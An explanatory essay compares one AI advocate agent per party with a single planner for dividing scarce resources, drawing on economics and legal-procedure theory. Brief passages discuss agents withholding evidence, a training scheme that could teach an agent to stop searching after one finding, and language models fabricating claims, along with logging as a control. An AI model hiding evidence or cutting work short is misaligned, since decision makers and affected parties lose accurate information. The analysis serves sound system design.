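# Dividing scarce resources: one agent per party or a single impartial planner

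## The two designs and how to compare them

When several parties together want more of a resource than there is, they can divide it in two broad ways. Each party, or constituency, can have an advocate, a person or an AI agent that argues or bargains for that constituency alone. Or one planner can serve all the parties by optimizing a single stated objective. Courts, budget committees, transplant networks and school systems use versions of both. Language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text, can act as agents when given tools and a goal, and anyone who builds allocation systems from them now faces the same choice.

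*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) illustrates the problem with a test scenario in which four researchers share a computing cluster for one night. Their 92 jobs need about 288 million tokens (the units of text providers use to meter a language model's work), but the budget is 100 million. Nadia has 40 test runs that a launch review will rely on. Viktor has 10 experiments for a paper, and the later ones add less than the first few. Omar has 40 routine checks and is willing to drop as many as necessary. Rosa has a two-stage build that would take 90 million tokens, and says it can wait until Friday. All of Nadia's runs and five of Viktor's experiments would fit, using 99 million tokens. But every job starts automatically within about 25 minutes. According to the cluster's planning figures, if nobody steps in, the budget runs out after a little over five hours, when runs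 that need fifteen hours are about a third done.

Paliskara and colleagues gave the night's work either to four agents, each acting for one researcher, or to a single agent acting for all four. The single agent usually got more valuable work finished.

Some companies now ration the same resource. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping their employees' use of AI. Apple cut some engineers' daily AI budgets from $300 to $200 in October and was weighing deeper cuts, according to *Apple tightens the purse strings on employee AI use* (Pandey, 2026). A flat cap per person is crude because it ignores what the work is worth. To do better, a person or an agent has to compare the value of different engineers' work. In many shared workspaces, nobody has chosen a design. Paliskara and colleagues point out that several people's agents can already meet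 in one code repository or one food-delivery cart.

### Four jobs and three arrangements

Dividing a resource involves four tasks: finding the facts, stating what each party wants, deciding, and enforcing the decision. On the cluster, the facts include how many tokens each job will use, and only Nadia's agent had the file with the best projections for her runs. What the researchers wanted appeared only in their opening messages. Separating facts from wants helps because an outsider can check a token count against a meter but has much less to check when Viktor asks for all ten experiments.

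Comparisons of the two designs can easily overlook enforcement. The cluster's policy let any agent cancel any job, whoever owned it, and a log recorded who did. A decision therefore held only as long as every agent respected it. Paliskara and colleagues also tried adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version, only the lead could change jobs. In another, the lead officially had the final say, but the other agents kept their controls, so the lead could not enforce its decisions.

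Legal scholars make a similar distinction. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes a 1978 theory in which the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker distinguished process control from decision control. Process control is control over how the information behind a decision is developed and selected. Decision control is the power to dictate the outcome. Three arrangements are possible, depending on who holds each kind of control.

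Advocates who must agree among themselves hold both kinds of control, because they bring the information and no division takes effect until they accept it. If they fail to agree, each party gets its default outcome.

In adversarial procedure, the usual form in the United States and England, advocates argue before a neutral judge. The advocates keep much of the process control, while the judge decides the case but does not investigate it.

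A planner collects reports from the constituencies, asks for more when necessary, and decides. The closest legal analogue is inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, in which the judge directs the search for evidence. Even a planner with full investigative powers depends on the constituencies to learn what they want.

| Arrangement | Finds facts | States wants | Decides | Enforces |
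|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates who must agree | Advocates | Advocates | Advocates, jointly | Advocates, or an outside authority |
| Advocates before a judge | Advocates | Advocates | Judge | The judge's institution |
| Planner | Planner, from reports and its own inquiries | Constituencies, in reports | Planner | Planner, if it controls the resource |

Both arrangements with advocates give each party its own agent, but they have different weaknesses. Advocates who bargain may never reach a decision, while a judge can always rule, but on evidence that interested parties selected. Working systems also mix the types. For example, a team lead who hears from four advocates and then allocates the budget is somewhere between a judge and a planner.

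### Why an impartial planner still needs a welfare rule

Suppose three clinics share ten units of some supply, and can take fractions of a unit. A unit is worth 5 to clinic A, which can use up to four. It is worth 3 to clinic B and 2 to clinic C, each of which can use up to six. Even a planner who knows all of this and has no favorites needs a welfare rule, the formula that determines which division is best. Three rules dominate the literature.

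The largest total sends each unit where it is worth most. A fills up first, B takes the remaining six, and C gets nothing.

The largest-product rule maximizes the product of the three clinics' values. If the clinics get a, b and c units, the product is 5a × 3b × 2c, or 30abc. With ten units to divide, it is largest when the three shares are equal.

The largest minimum makes the worst-off clinic's value as high as possible. Here that means all three values are equal, so 5a = 3b = 2c. If each clinic's value is v, the units add up to v/5 + v/3 + v/2 = 10, so v is about 9.68.

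| Rule | Units to A, B, C | Value to A, B, C | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 4, 6, 0 | 20, 18, 0 | 38 |
| Largest product | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 16.7, 10, 6.7 | 33.3 |
| Largest minimum | 1.94, 3.23, 4.84 | 9.7, 9.7, 9.7 | 29.0 |

All three rules are impartial in the sense that swapping the clinics' names doesn't change the allocation. But Clinic C's share ranges from zero to almost half of the supply, depending on the rule.

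*The Price of Fairness*, by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, explains the case for each rule. Maximizing the total is the classical utilitarian principle, and critics object that it can ruin a few parties for the benefit of the rest. Maximizing the product comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining. Under this rule, moving some of the resource is justified if the gainer's value rises by a larger percentage than the loser's falls. Maximizing the minimum follows the philosopher John Rawls in giving priority to the least well off. The paper concludes that no single principle is universally accepted. This is partly because economists have proposed five seemingly modest requirements for a fair division between two parties, such as wasting nothing and treating the parties symmetrically, and under mild assumptions no rule satisfies all five.

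The three rules are points on one scale. In *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (2012), Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis use a family of objectives that sum u^(1−α)/(1−α) over all parties, where u is a party's value and α measures aversion to inequality. Setting α to 0 gives the largest total. As α approaches 1, the result approaches the largest product, and as α grows without limit, it approaches the largest minimum. A planner who adopts this family only has to choose α to choose a rule, but no fact about the clinics determines its value.

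A more equal rule usually lowers the total value. Bertsimas and colleagues define the price of fairness as the share of the largest total that a fairer rule gives up. For the clinics, it is about 12% under the largest product and 24% under the largest minimum. They also proved limits on this loss when n parties could each reach the same maximum if served alone and the achievable combinations of values form a convex set (any mixture of two achievable combinations is also achievable). The loss is then at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under the largest product and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under the largest minimum. These limits are 25% and 36% with four parties, and 81% and 96% with a hundred. The typical loss may be far smaller than these worst cases. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) cites an earlier construction in which, under restrictive assumptions, a division that favors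 the worst-off comes close to the largest total as the problem grows.

Any rule for dividing the resource also needs a measure of how well off each party is. The table uses each clinic's raw value. Bertsimas and colleagues instead divide each party's value by the most it could get if it had the whole resource, which is 20 for A, 18 for B and 12 for C. Equalizing those fractions gives A 2.5 units and B and C 3.75 each, for a total value of 31.25.

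The largest product also depends on the parties' default outcomes, because Nash's version multiplies their gains over those outcomes. The table assumes that every clinic gets nothing without a deal. If an old contract guarantees C four units even without a deal, the same rule gives A and B two units each and C six. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) makes the general point that rational bargaining from an unfair starting point can end in an unfair division.

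So someone has to choose the welfare rule, and with AI planners it is easy to skip that choice. In the scenario by Paliskara and colleagues, the single agent received a request that ended "Do your best for everyone." The score was the total value of finished work as a share of the best possible total. An agent could reasonably have taken the request to mean equal shares, and it would have scored badly. The team lead had clearer instructions, which were to put the budget where it did the most good per token and not to anchor on equal shares. Paliskara and colleagues also rescored the runs with different job values in the same order of priority, to test how much their results depended on the values they had assigned. The comparison between designs barely changed. But they still added up the values each time, so they did not test the choice of welfare rule.

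*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) studies this unmade choice. In the benchmark, a language model assigns work to a community of smaller models over a long period. The benchmark scores both the return on the work and the Gini coefficient of that return, a standard measure of inequality, to find out which values the allocating model's decisions reflect.

### Accuracy, manipulation and deadlock

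The two arrangements can be compared on three measures. The first, accuracy, is how close a decision comes to the correct finding or to the best achievable division. The accuracy of a division can be measured only after someone chooses a welfare rule, such as maximizing the total, the product or the minimum of the clinics' welfare. Giving each of three clinics 3.33 units achieves 88% of the largest total, 100% of the largest product and 69% of the largest minimum. Giving them 4, 6 and 0 units achieves 100% of the largest total but zero on the other two. An experiment that finds planners more accurate than advocates therefore shows this only for the scoring rule it used.

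Manipulation is gaining a better share by misreporting, hiding evidence, or influencing the decision maker through anything other than relevant facts. Clinic C might overstate what a unit is worth to it, and Nadia's agent might withhold its projections. The third kind can be as mild as being pleasant to deal with. To guard against it, one version of the team lead's instructions allowed a team's cooperativeness or candor to correct the lead's estimates, but never to shift the allocation by itself.

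Deadlock is a failure to decide in time, so that the default outcome applies. How much it matters depends on the default. Two museums that cannot agree over a bequest lose some months. On the cluster, a night without a decision uses up the whole budget on unfinished jobs. A planner has the advantage of having nobody to disagree with, but the parties can still refuse to go along with its plan.

### What theory, experiments and field evidence can show

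Theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions. For instance, Bertsimas and colleagues derive exact bounds on the price of fairness, but they assume a decision maker who has complete knowledge of the parties' preferences and absolute control of the allocation, which rules out manipulation.

An experiment can show that a design causes a difference, at least under the conditions tested, if the designs differ in nothing else, but that is hard to arrange. Paliskara and colleagues found that teams with a lead beat leaderless teams at every size they tried. However, even the plainest version of the lead came with the instruction about the most good per token, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of having a lead from the benefit of having a stated objective. Designs should also have the same information and the same amount of computation (matched compute). *Groups of AI agents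 underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) proposes testing a coordinating AI by giving the same observations to a simple scheduling program and counting the jobs that each completes by the deadline. A tie would suggest that the gain came mostly from central assignment rather than from the AI.

Field evidence comes from parties who have real stakes and have had years to adapt. For example, air traffic delays cost U.S. passenger airlines about $10 billion in direct operating costs in the year to September 2008, according to an estimate that Bertsimas and colleagues quote. Researchers had proposed many schedules that would cut the total cost, but the vast majority went unused, ostensibly because some airlines would have ended up worse off than before. A laboratory study would be unlikely to reveal this, because its volunteers don't have an airline's money at stake.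 But nobody assigned the schedules at random, so other obstacles may also have kept them from being used.

Much of the best evidence on advocates comes from courts, but a court's fact-finding is a different task from dividing goods. Whether a driver stopped at a red light has a true answer that does not depend on a welfare rule. In Sevier's account, Thibaut and Walker separated disputes about truth, in which all sides gain from the correct answer, from conflicts of interest, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They wanted inquisitorial procedure for disputes about truth and adversarial procedure for conflicts of interest, and they put all legal cases in the second group. Sevier's experiments suggest that the public classifies legal cases differently. Participants saw a "whodunit" murder case as far more about truth than about justice, and they saw the liability phase of a trial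 as chiefly about truth and the punishment phase as chiefly about just allocation.

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) doubted that a judge was any use for complicated divisions. Fuller's example is a collection of paintings left to two museums "in equal shares." If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so every assignment changes the case for every other. Fuller called such problems polycentric and compared them to a spider web, in which a pull on one strand shifts the tension everywhere. Because the parties have no single clear issue to argue about, their right to present proofs and arguments loses its meaning. Fuller thought only managerial direction and contract were suitable for strongly polycentric problems. These methods correspond to a planner and to advocates who must agree.

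Fuller's view conflicts less than it seems to with that of Thibaut and Walker, who assigned conflicts over distribution to an adversarial hearing. They had in mind disputes in which money flows from one party to another, and they valued adversarial procedure largely because the parties experience it as fair. Fuller was asking whether argument before a judge can find a sensible division when there are many interacting pieces. Theil (2015), in *Polycentricity*, objects that common-law courts have coped with countless polycentric issues, though Fuller had already conceded that polycentricity is a matter of degree. A judge could probably divide ten units among three clinics, but 92 jobs competing for one budget look much more like the spider web. Evidence that advocates help a court find the truth therefore applies most directly to the factual questions in an allocation, such as how many tokens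 Nadia's runs will really use.

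## Theory: when partisan advocates uncover more than a neutral investigator

Somebody has to look for the facts behind an allocation, and outsiders can rarely tell how hard that person looked. In *Advocates*, an influential economics paper, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked whether one neutral investigator or two advocates with opposite aims would search more thoroughly. They argued for advocates because it is hard to reward a neutral person for finding evidence that changes nothing, not because of fairness or the right to be heard.

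### Why conflicting evidence weakens a neutral investigator's incentives

Suppose a health service has a grant that it can give to North clinic, give to South clinic, or split equally. There may be evidence that North needs the money more and, independently, evidence that South does. Searching for either kind takes the searcher effort K and succeeds with probability x. If the search turns up evidence for only one clinic, that clinic gets the whole grant. The service splits the grant if the search turns up nothing, or if it turns up both kinds of evidence, because they cancel out. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole 1993), a lecture that drew on early work with Dewatripont, used almost the same example.

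*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the 1999 model and sets out some further assumptions the argument needs. The service sees the evidence but cannot verify the evidence or the searchers' effort well enough to write either into a contract. Pay can therefore depend only on the decision, and it cannot be negative. Searchers can neither forge evidence nor hide what they find.

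Some advocates are rewarded according to the decision itself. A client pays a lawyer according to whether the case succeeds and how large the damages are, and voters judge representatives on what they obtained for their constituents. Tirole admitted to overstating how far rewards depend on the decision, since people close to it also remember who argued well.

Suppose first that the service hires one neutral investigator, who earns w if either clinic wins the grant and nothing if the service splits it. Paying for a split would reward idleness, because an investigator who does nothing always produces one. A single search leads to a win with probability x. Two searches lead to a win only if exactly one of them succeeds, which has probability 2x(1 − x). The second search is worth the effort if

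2x(1 − x)w − 2K ≥ xw − K, or w ≥ K/[x(1 − 2x)].

Suppose x is 0.4 and K is 1. The second search then raises the chance of a win only from 40% to 48%, so w has to be 12.5 for the search to be worth its cost of 1. The investigator collects w 48% of the time, so expected pay is 6. The two searches cost 2, and the other 4 is an economic rent, meaning pay beyond the cost of the work.

Suppose the service instead hires two advocates. North's advocate earns w only if North gets the grant, and South's only if South does. If both search, each wins with probability x(1 − x), or 24%. Searching is worthwhile for them if w is at least K/[x(1 − x)], about 4.17. At that minimum, each advocate expects to earn 0.24 × 4.17 = 1, the cost of one search. Together they cost the service 2, a third of what the neutral investigator costs. Both designs produce the same evidence and decisions, so in this example advocates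 are cheaper but no more accurate.

The size of the saving depends on how often searches succeed.

| Chance that a search succeeds | Expected pay, one neutral investigator | Expected pay, two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.5 or more | No amount is enough | 2 |

When evidence is rare, two findings seldom cancel out, and a neutral investigator costs only a little more than advocates. Once x reaches one half, a second search no longer raises the chance of a win, so no reward for a win can persuade the investigator to make it. Advocates then improve accuracy, because only they can be induced to complete both searches.

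The advantage disappears if the service can pay for evidence directly. Tirole noted that a single investigator paid K/x for each piece of evidence, or 2.5 in the example, would search both sides for an expected total payment of 2.

Advocates also become more expensive when evidence arrives over time. Beniers and colleagues divided the search into two periods. If North's advocate finds something in the first period, South's can get a split at best, and will keep looking only if the service pays for a split. The service then sometimes pays advocates who found nothing. Suppose evidence for each side exists with probability 0.8 and each search finds existing evidence half the time, so that a first search still succeeds 40% of the time. Under the paper's formulas, each advocate then receives an expected payment of 3 for searches that cost 1.6 on average.

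Taking turns reduces this rent, because the service can base the second advocate's pay on what the first one found. Beniers and colleagues think this helps explain why, in most European countries, spending ministries first argue for their budgets and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. The drawback is a slower decision or a less thorough search.

### What happens when searchers can hide evidence

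Tirole also considered investigators who can conceal what they find. A neutral investigator who finds evidence for both clinics can suppress one piece and collect the reward for a clear win. This makes the second search more attractive. In the example, the necessary w falls from 12.5 to 4.17 and expected pay falls from 6 to 2.67. But in the 16% of cases where both searches succeed, one clinic gets a grant that the service should have split.

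Unlike a lone investigator, an advocate hides evidence that hurts its own side. An environment ministry looking for the harm done by pollution may learn that pollution is expensive to curb, and it has no reason to tell anyone. The service may then split the grant because one side is hiding bad news and the other has found nothing. Tirole called this "excessive balancing." So when evidence can be hidden, advocates tend to produce too many compromises, while a lone investigator tends to produce too many clear wins.

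How much a party gains by hiding evidence depends on the judge. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies parties who have the facts and can conceal but not falsify them. A sophisticated judge understands the parties' motives and draws conclusions from what is missing. If a clinic could easily document its waiting list but doesn't, the judge assumes that the list is short. A clinic whose list is longer than the judge would assume therefore has a reason to document it, even if it has no rival.

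Rival advocates help an unsophisticated judge, who considers only what somebody presents. Any fact that North would rather omit is likely to help South, so South presents it. The judge can become well informed without wondering what either side left out.

For that to happen, the rival must have the fact, be able to prove it, and gain from doing so. Only Nadia's agent held the projections, so if they had hurt her case, no rival on the computing cluster could have produced them. The parties' interests must also conflict over that fact. North and South have no reason to reveal that a third clinic, which has no advocate, needs the grant more than either of them. Finally, reporting must take few resources. Emons and Fluet found in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* that when presenting facts uses up resources, opposed parties typically never reveal everything.

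Rival advocates may be useful even to a planner who can investigate. In a 1998 model of arbitration, the economist Hyun Song Shin found that an adversarial procedure was strictly better than relying on the arbitrator's own investigation, even when the arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as the two parties.

As a simplified example, suppose an arbitrator must decide whether North's roof needs replacing, and either answer is equally likely. An arbitrator who investigates alone learns the truth with probability 0.6 and otherwise guesses, so 20% of decisions are wrong. Suppose instead that the parties investigate. If the roof is bad, North finds proof with probability 0.8. If it is sound, South finds proof with probability 0.4. The average chance of finding proof is still 0.6. When neither side produces proof, the arbitrator should rule against North, because North would probably have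 had proof of a bad roof. The arbitrator is then wrong only when the roof is bad and North has no proof, which happens 10% of the time.

The whole improvement comes from interpreting silence correctly. If the arbitrator tossed a coin whenever both sides were silent, the error rate would return to 20%. It would also be 20% if each party had proof with probability 0.6, because their silence would then be no evidence for either side. Shin attributed the advantage to increasing returns. The better informed an interested party is, the more the arbitrator can infer from its silence, and improving the arbitrator's own information has no similar effect. But the arbitrator has to know which party is better informed, and an outsider dividing a budget among unfamiliar teams may not know this.

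### Exaggeration, concealment and unequal means

The parties cannot exaggerate in any of these models. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, allow exaggeration at a cost, for example by hiring expert witnesses who charge more the further they depart from the facts. The dispute is over a sum of money, such as damages. Both parties know the correct sum, but the arbiter knows only its average and spread across similar cases. Testifying costs a fixed amount, γ, plus half the square of the exaggeration.

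Under the adversarial procedure, each party decides whether to testify. If the correct sum is within γ of the average, neither testifies, and the arbiter awards the average. Otherwise the party favored by the truth testifies and exaggerates, by an amount that approaches one unit in extreme cases. The arbiter expects this, subtracts the exaggeration and awards the correct sum. The exaggeration is pure waste, but a party that stopped exaggerating on its own would get less than its due, because the arbiter would still subtract the expected amount.

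Under the inquisitorial procedure, the arbiter decides in advance to hear nobody, one party or both. A party that testifies alone exaggerates by one unit. When both must testify, each exaggerates by half a unit because its statement carries half the weight. Hearing one party costs γ + 0.5 and hearing both costs 2γ + 0.25. This arbiter doesn't investigate, so the comparison is about who controls the hearing. It applies better to a planner who chooses which reports to request than to one who gathers the facts alone.

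Which procedure does better depends on how much accuracy is worth. Emons and Fluet (2011) also solved a simpler version in which nobody can exaggerate. Suppose the correct sum follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, testimony costs 1, and any error has a social cost of θ times its square. Their formulas then give an expected loss of about 0.32 + 0.20θ under the adversarial procedure, where the parties decide whether to testify. Under the inquisitorial procedure, where the arbiter decides, the expected loss is the smaller of θ and 1. The adversarial procedure does better when θ is between about 0.4 and 3.4. When θ is 1, for instance, the expected loss is about 0.52 under the adversarial procedure and 1 under the inquisitorial procedure.

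Parties have an advantage in that middle range because they know when their evidence would matter and can avoid the expense when it wouldn't. If accuracy is worth little, even their occasional testimony is wasteful. If it is worth a great deal, the small errors they leave in ordinary cases add up to more than the cost of always hearing someone. When the model again allows exaggeration, the inquisitorial procedure does better at any value of accuracy if the parties would spend heavily on distortion and the fixed cost of testifying is low. In their 2009 version, Emons and Fluet concluded that the arbiter does best by refusing testimony, requiring it, or leaving the choice to the parties, depending on the case.

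*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (Kim, 2014) compares a judge who gathers information for a yes-or-no decision with advocates who gather it and report to the judge. The advocates work harder, and the judge also learns from their silences, but some of what they learn never reaches the judge. When enough information is lost this way, a judge who investigates alone is more accurate despite making less effort. *Centralized versus Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim, 2017) finds a similar trade-off with expert witnesses. A litigant may pay for an expert when a judge would not, but for a given amount of advice, the judge decides more accurately with the court's own expert.

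Cross-examination is the usual legal remedy for concealment. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, found that on its own it makes decisions worse. A skilled questioner exposes some dishonest witnesses but makes some honest ones look dishonest, so for given evidence the error rate stays the same and part of the risk of error moves to the other side. The parties anticipate this and invest less in finding evidence. Letting a witness's own side ask follow-up questions lowers the error rate for given evidence, but the parties still have less reason to search than they would without cross-examination.

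Most of these models also give both sides the means to search. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost. They still concluded that the inquisitorial procedure may be better, because the state controls all spending on investigation, while under the adversarial procedure a party's wealth limits what it can spend.

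In the example of the two clinics, suppose South cannot afford to search for evidence. When evidence exists on both sides, North gets the whole grant instead of half. When only South has a case, the service splits a grant that South should have won. With x at 0.4, the first situation makes up 16% of cases and the second 24%, so 40% of decisions change, all in North's favor.

### Do the arguments apply to AI investigators that work without pay?

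Dewatripont and Tirole's argument holds only if the searcher bears the cost of searching and receives a reward that depends only on the decision. An AI agent earns no wages, and its operator pays for the computation. If the agent makes the searches it is told to make, the operator can order both searches and pay 2 under either design, so the gap between 6 and 2 disappears.

Training could give an AI agent the same weak incentive to keep searching that a neutral investigator has. Suppose a developer rewards an agent in training whenever its report leads the service to favor one clinic, and penalizes long searches. Two findings that cancel out would then earn the agent nothing, so it could learn to stop after the first. The remedy is Tirole's direct payment, here a training reward for each relevant piece of evidence that checks out, whichever side it helps. This is easier with an AI agent than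 with a lawyer if the developer can inspect the agent's searches, but someone still has to judge which findings are relevant.

Partisanship can also motivate agents to search when their pay doesn't depend on the decision. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) modeled an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision maker but starts with a different belief about the facts. The further apart their beliefs are, the more reason the adviser has to gather information, but the less of it the adviser reveals. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends Dewatripont and Tirole's approach to contracts that reward information as well as decisions, and concludes that partisans still cost less than impartial agents. Neither result guarantees that an AI agent told to argue for South will search as hard as a person who believes in South's case. Only experiments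 can settle that. Laboratory studies of legal procedure and tests of AI debate each cover part of the question.

The results of Milgrom and Roberts and of Shin don't depend on pay. They apply to AI advocates that present what helps their side and cannot fabricate evidence, as long as a rival can supply the missing facts or the judge interprets silence correctly. Language models can easily produce false statements, so an external constraint has to prevent fabrication, such as a rule that every claim must point to a file the judge can open.

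Fluet and Lanzi note that no party would hide evidence if cross-examination could detect concealment without error. An operator who logs every document an agent opens comes closer to error-free detection than a court can, so concealment may be easier to control among agents. Such logs would weaken Kim's objection to advocates, but they would also make a single neutral agent easier to supervise, which removes part of the reason for having advocates.

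Whether the advocates have equal means depends on who supplies them. A single operator running both can give them the same model and budget. If each party brings its own agent, the richer party can buy a stronger model or a longer search, and Demougin and Deffains's objection applies in full.

Another argument for advocates is that they can help keep the decision maker honest. Tirole's example assumes honesty, but *Information provision and monitoring of the decision maker*, by Iossa and Palumbo, considers a decision maker who may be opportunistic and whose rulings the losing party can appeal. Appeals worked better as a check when the parties had supplied the evidence than when an independent investigator had. An AI planner that gathers all the evidence itself may therefore be harder to hold to account, even if its search is thorough.

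## Theory: what a planner can learn from interested parties, and why bargaining fails

A planner has to ask the parties what they want, and they may exaggerate. Advocates who bargain with one another have the same problem, because each knows what its own side would settle for but can only guess about the others. Economists analyze both cases with the same mathematics. The planner has advantages over bargaining advocates, but it does not automatically get more accurate information about what the parties want.

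### Why a planner can match any bargain

Bargaining is in equilibrium when no party could do better by changing only its own strategy. According to the revelation principle, a planner who can commit to a rule can achieve anything that bargaining achieves in equilibrium. The planner asks each party to report confidentially what it wants, under a rule that makes honesty each party's best choice as long as the others are honest.

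Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove in a few lines that a planner can reproduce the equilibrium outcome of any negotiation without giving the parties a reason to lie. The planner asks the parties what they want, works out how each would have bargained, and imposes the outcome they would have reached. Suppose Viktor, on the computing cluster, would have demanded ten experiments to end up with five. The planner inflates his request for him and gives him five. If Viktor could gain by lying to this planner, he could also have gained in the original negotiation by bargaining as if the lie were true, so that negotiation would not have been in equilibrium.

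So the best planner never does worse than bargainers in equilibrium. But the copied rule has to leave Viktor as well off as his inflated demands would have, so a planner who uses it loses whatever bargaining loses to exaggeration.

The proof assumes that communication takes no time or effort and that the parties already know the relevant facts, so it leaves out the effort of searching for them, which Dewatripont and Tirole studied. The parties also have to trust the planner to keep to its rule after it has read their reports. Rosa admitted that her two-stage build could wait until Friday. If the planner cancels tonight's build because of that admission and then forgets to run it on Friday, she will call her next build urgent. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) point out in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* that the right rule may also depend in complicated ways on what the parties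 believe about each other. A planner may not know those beliefs.

### How much the parties would have to tell the planner

The economist Friedrich Hayek considered communication the main obstacle to central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place." A shipper, for example, earns a living by knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half empty. A central board would have to rely on statistics, which lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be crucial to the decision.

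Hayek wanted to leave such decisions to people on the spot, who would learn about everyone else from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economize, even though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. This is an argument for markets more than for advocates. Four advocates in a meeting have to put their knowledge into words just as they would for a planner, and a planner can use prices too, for instance by charging each researcher for tokens.

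In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) measured how much the parties might have to communicate. If 30 different items are being divided, and the value of each may depend on what else a party gets, a full report must give a value for every possible bundle, which takes more than a billion numbers. Asking only about the bundles that seem relevant does not generally avoid this problem. Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure that always finds the largest total value must also find supporting prices, meaning prices at which each party would choose the bundle it receives. In general, that takes a separate price for every bundle, even if everyone is honest.

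Accepting less than the largest total value doesn't necessarily reduce the communication needed. A simple procedure gives everything to whichever party values it most. With two parties and 40 items, guaranteeing a better result than this can require 16 gigabytes of messages, which Nisan and Segal equate to 164 years of typing. AI agents could exchange that much in minutes, but someone would still have to work out what all the bundles of items are worth. The requirement also roughly doubles with each extra item, so under the same formula it reaches almost 14 million gigabytes at 60 items.

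These limits are worst cases, and real preferences are usually simpler. If the units are identical, as tokens are, the parties can round off their values and still come close to the largest total value. Their messages also grow very little as the number of units rises. Fuller's paintings are closer to the worst case because their values to a museum depend on one another. But the limits apply to every procedure, including bargaining, so they give no reason to prefer using advocates to solve Fuller's polycentric problems.

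### What a clinic can gain by misreporting

Each of the three clinics sharing ten units can describe what it wants with two numbers, the value it places on a unit (5 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C) and the most units it can use (4 for A, 6 for B and 6 for C). Even a report this short can be false, and the table shows what happens if C lies about its value per unit while A and B are honest.

| Rule | C's claim per unit | Units to C, honest and false | True value to C, honest and false | True total, honest and false |
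|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 4 | 0 and 6 | 0 and 12 | 38 and 32 |
| Largest product | Any | 3.33 and 3.33 | 6.7 and 6.7 | 33.3 and 33.3 |
| Largest minimum | 1.25 | 4.84 and 6 | 9.7 and 12 | 29.0 and 27.0 |

Under the largest-total rule, C gains by exaggerating its value. If it claims 4 per unit, it ranks ahead of B, so the planner gives A four units, B nothing and C six. Under the largest-minimum rule, C gains by understating its value. The planner thinks C gets little from each unit, so it compensates by giving C all six units it can use. A and B then get 7.5 each, down from 9.7.

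Under the largest-product rule, neither lie has any effect. Doubling C's value per unit doubles the product for every possible division, so the best division stays the same. C can still gain by claiming that its first two units would do no good on their own. The planner then maximizes a × b × (c − 2), and C's share rises from 3.33 to 4.67 units. C could also exaggerate its default outcome. A planner using this rule therefore has to check contracts and minimum requirements, which is probably easier than checking how much a clinic values a unit.

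### Charging each party for what it takes from the others

Under the largest-total rule, a planner can remove the gain from lying by charging for the resource with Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments. The planner chooses the division with the largest total reported value, and each party pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value the others receive.

Suppose C again claims 4 per unit and gets six units. Without C, A and B would have had 20 and 18, or 38 together. With C, they have 20 together. C therefore pays the difference, 18, for units that are worth 12 to it. If C had reported honestly, it would have received no units and paid nothing.

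No other lie helps C either. After the payment, C is left with the true value of its own units, plus the value that A and B report for theirs, minus 38. C's report cannot change the 38, so C does best when the planner maximizes the sum of C's true value and the others' reported values. The planner does this if C reports honestly. The same reasoning applies to every clinic, whatever the others report, so the rule is strategy-proof, meaning no party can gain by misreporting what it wants.

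The payments can be large. If everyone is honest, A pays 8, because C would otherwise get four units. B pays 12, because C would otherwise get six. Together they pay 20 for supplies worth 38. If the planner refunded each payment, the clinics would again have a reason to lie.

The clinics could also collude. If C reports that it has no use for the supplies, it still gets nothing, but A and B pay nothing because they no longer appear to take anything from anyone. They could offer C part of the 20 they save.

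The method also suits only one of the three welfare rules. It works by giving every party a stake in the total, so it doesn't help a planner who wants to favor the worst-off. And it measures need by willingness to pay, so a poor clinic may be unable to show how much it needs.

### What is left when nobody can pay

Many planners cannot charge at all. Most countries forbid the sale of organs, and public schools don't sell places. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, without payments, the only strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship, in which one party always gets its favorite outcome. This result holds when the parties may rank the possible outcomes in any order, at least three outcomes can actually occur, and chance plays no role.

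For example, suppose nine departments vote on three spending plans, and the plan with the most votes wins. Four prefer X, then Y, then Z. Three prefer Y, then X, then Z. The other two prefer Z, then Y, then X. If all vote honestly, X wins with four votes. But if the two supporters of Z vote for Y, which they prefer to X, Y wins five to four. A more elaborate voting rule might prevent this manipulation, but Gibbard proved that it would leave an opportunity for another unless it made one department a dictator.

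A planner can escape this result by limiting the choice to two outcomes, because a majority vote between them is strategy-proof. With more outcomes, majority rule can still be strategy-proof if some rankings never occur. For example, if the plans are ordered from cheap to expensive and each party likes a plan less the further it is from that party's ideal, majority rule is strategy-proof. Dasgupta and Maskin proved that majority rule is the only voting rule that can satisfy both strategy-proofness and certain other basic requirements.

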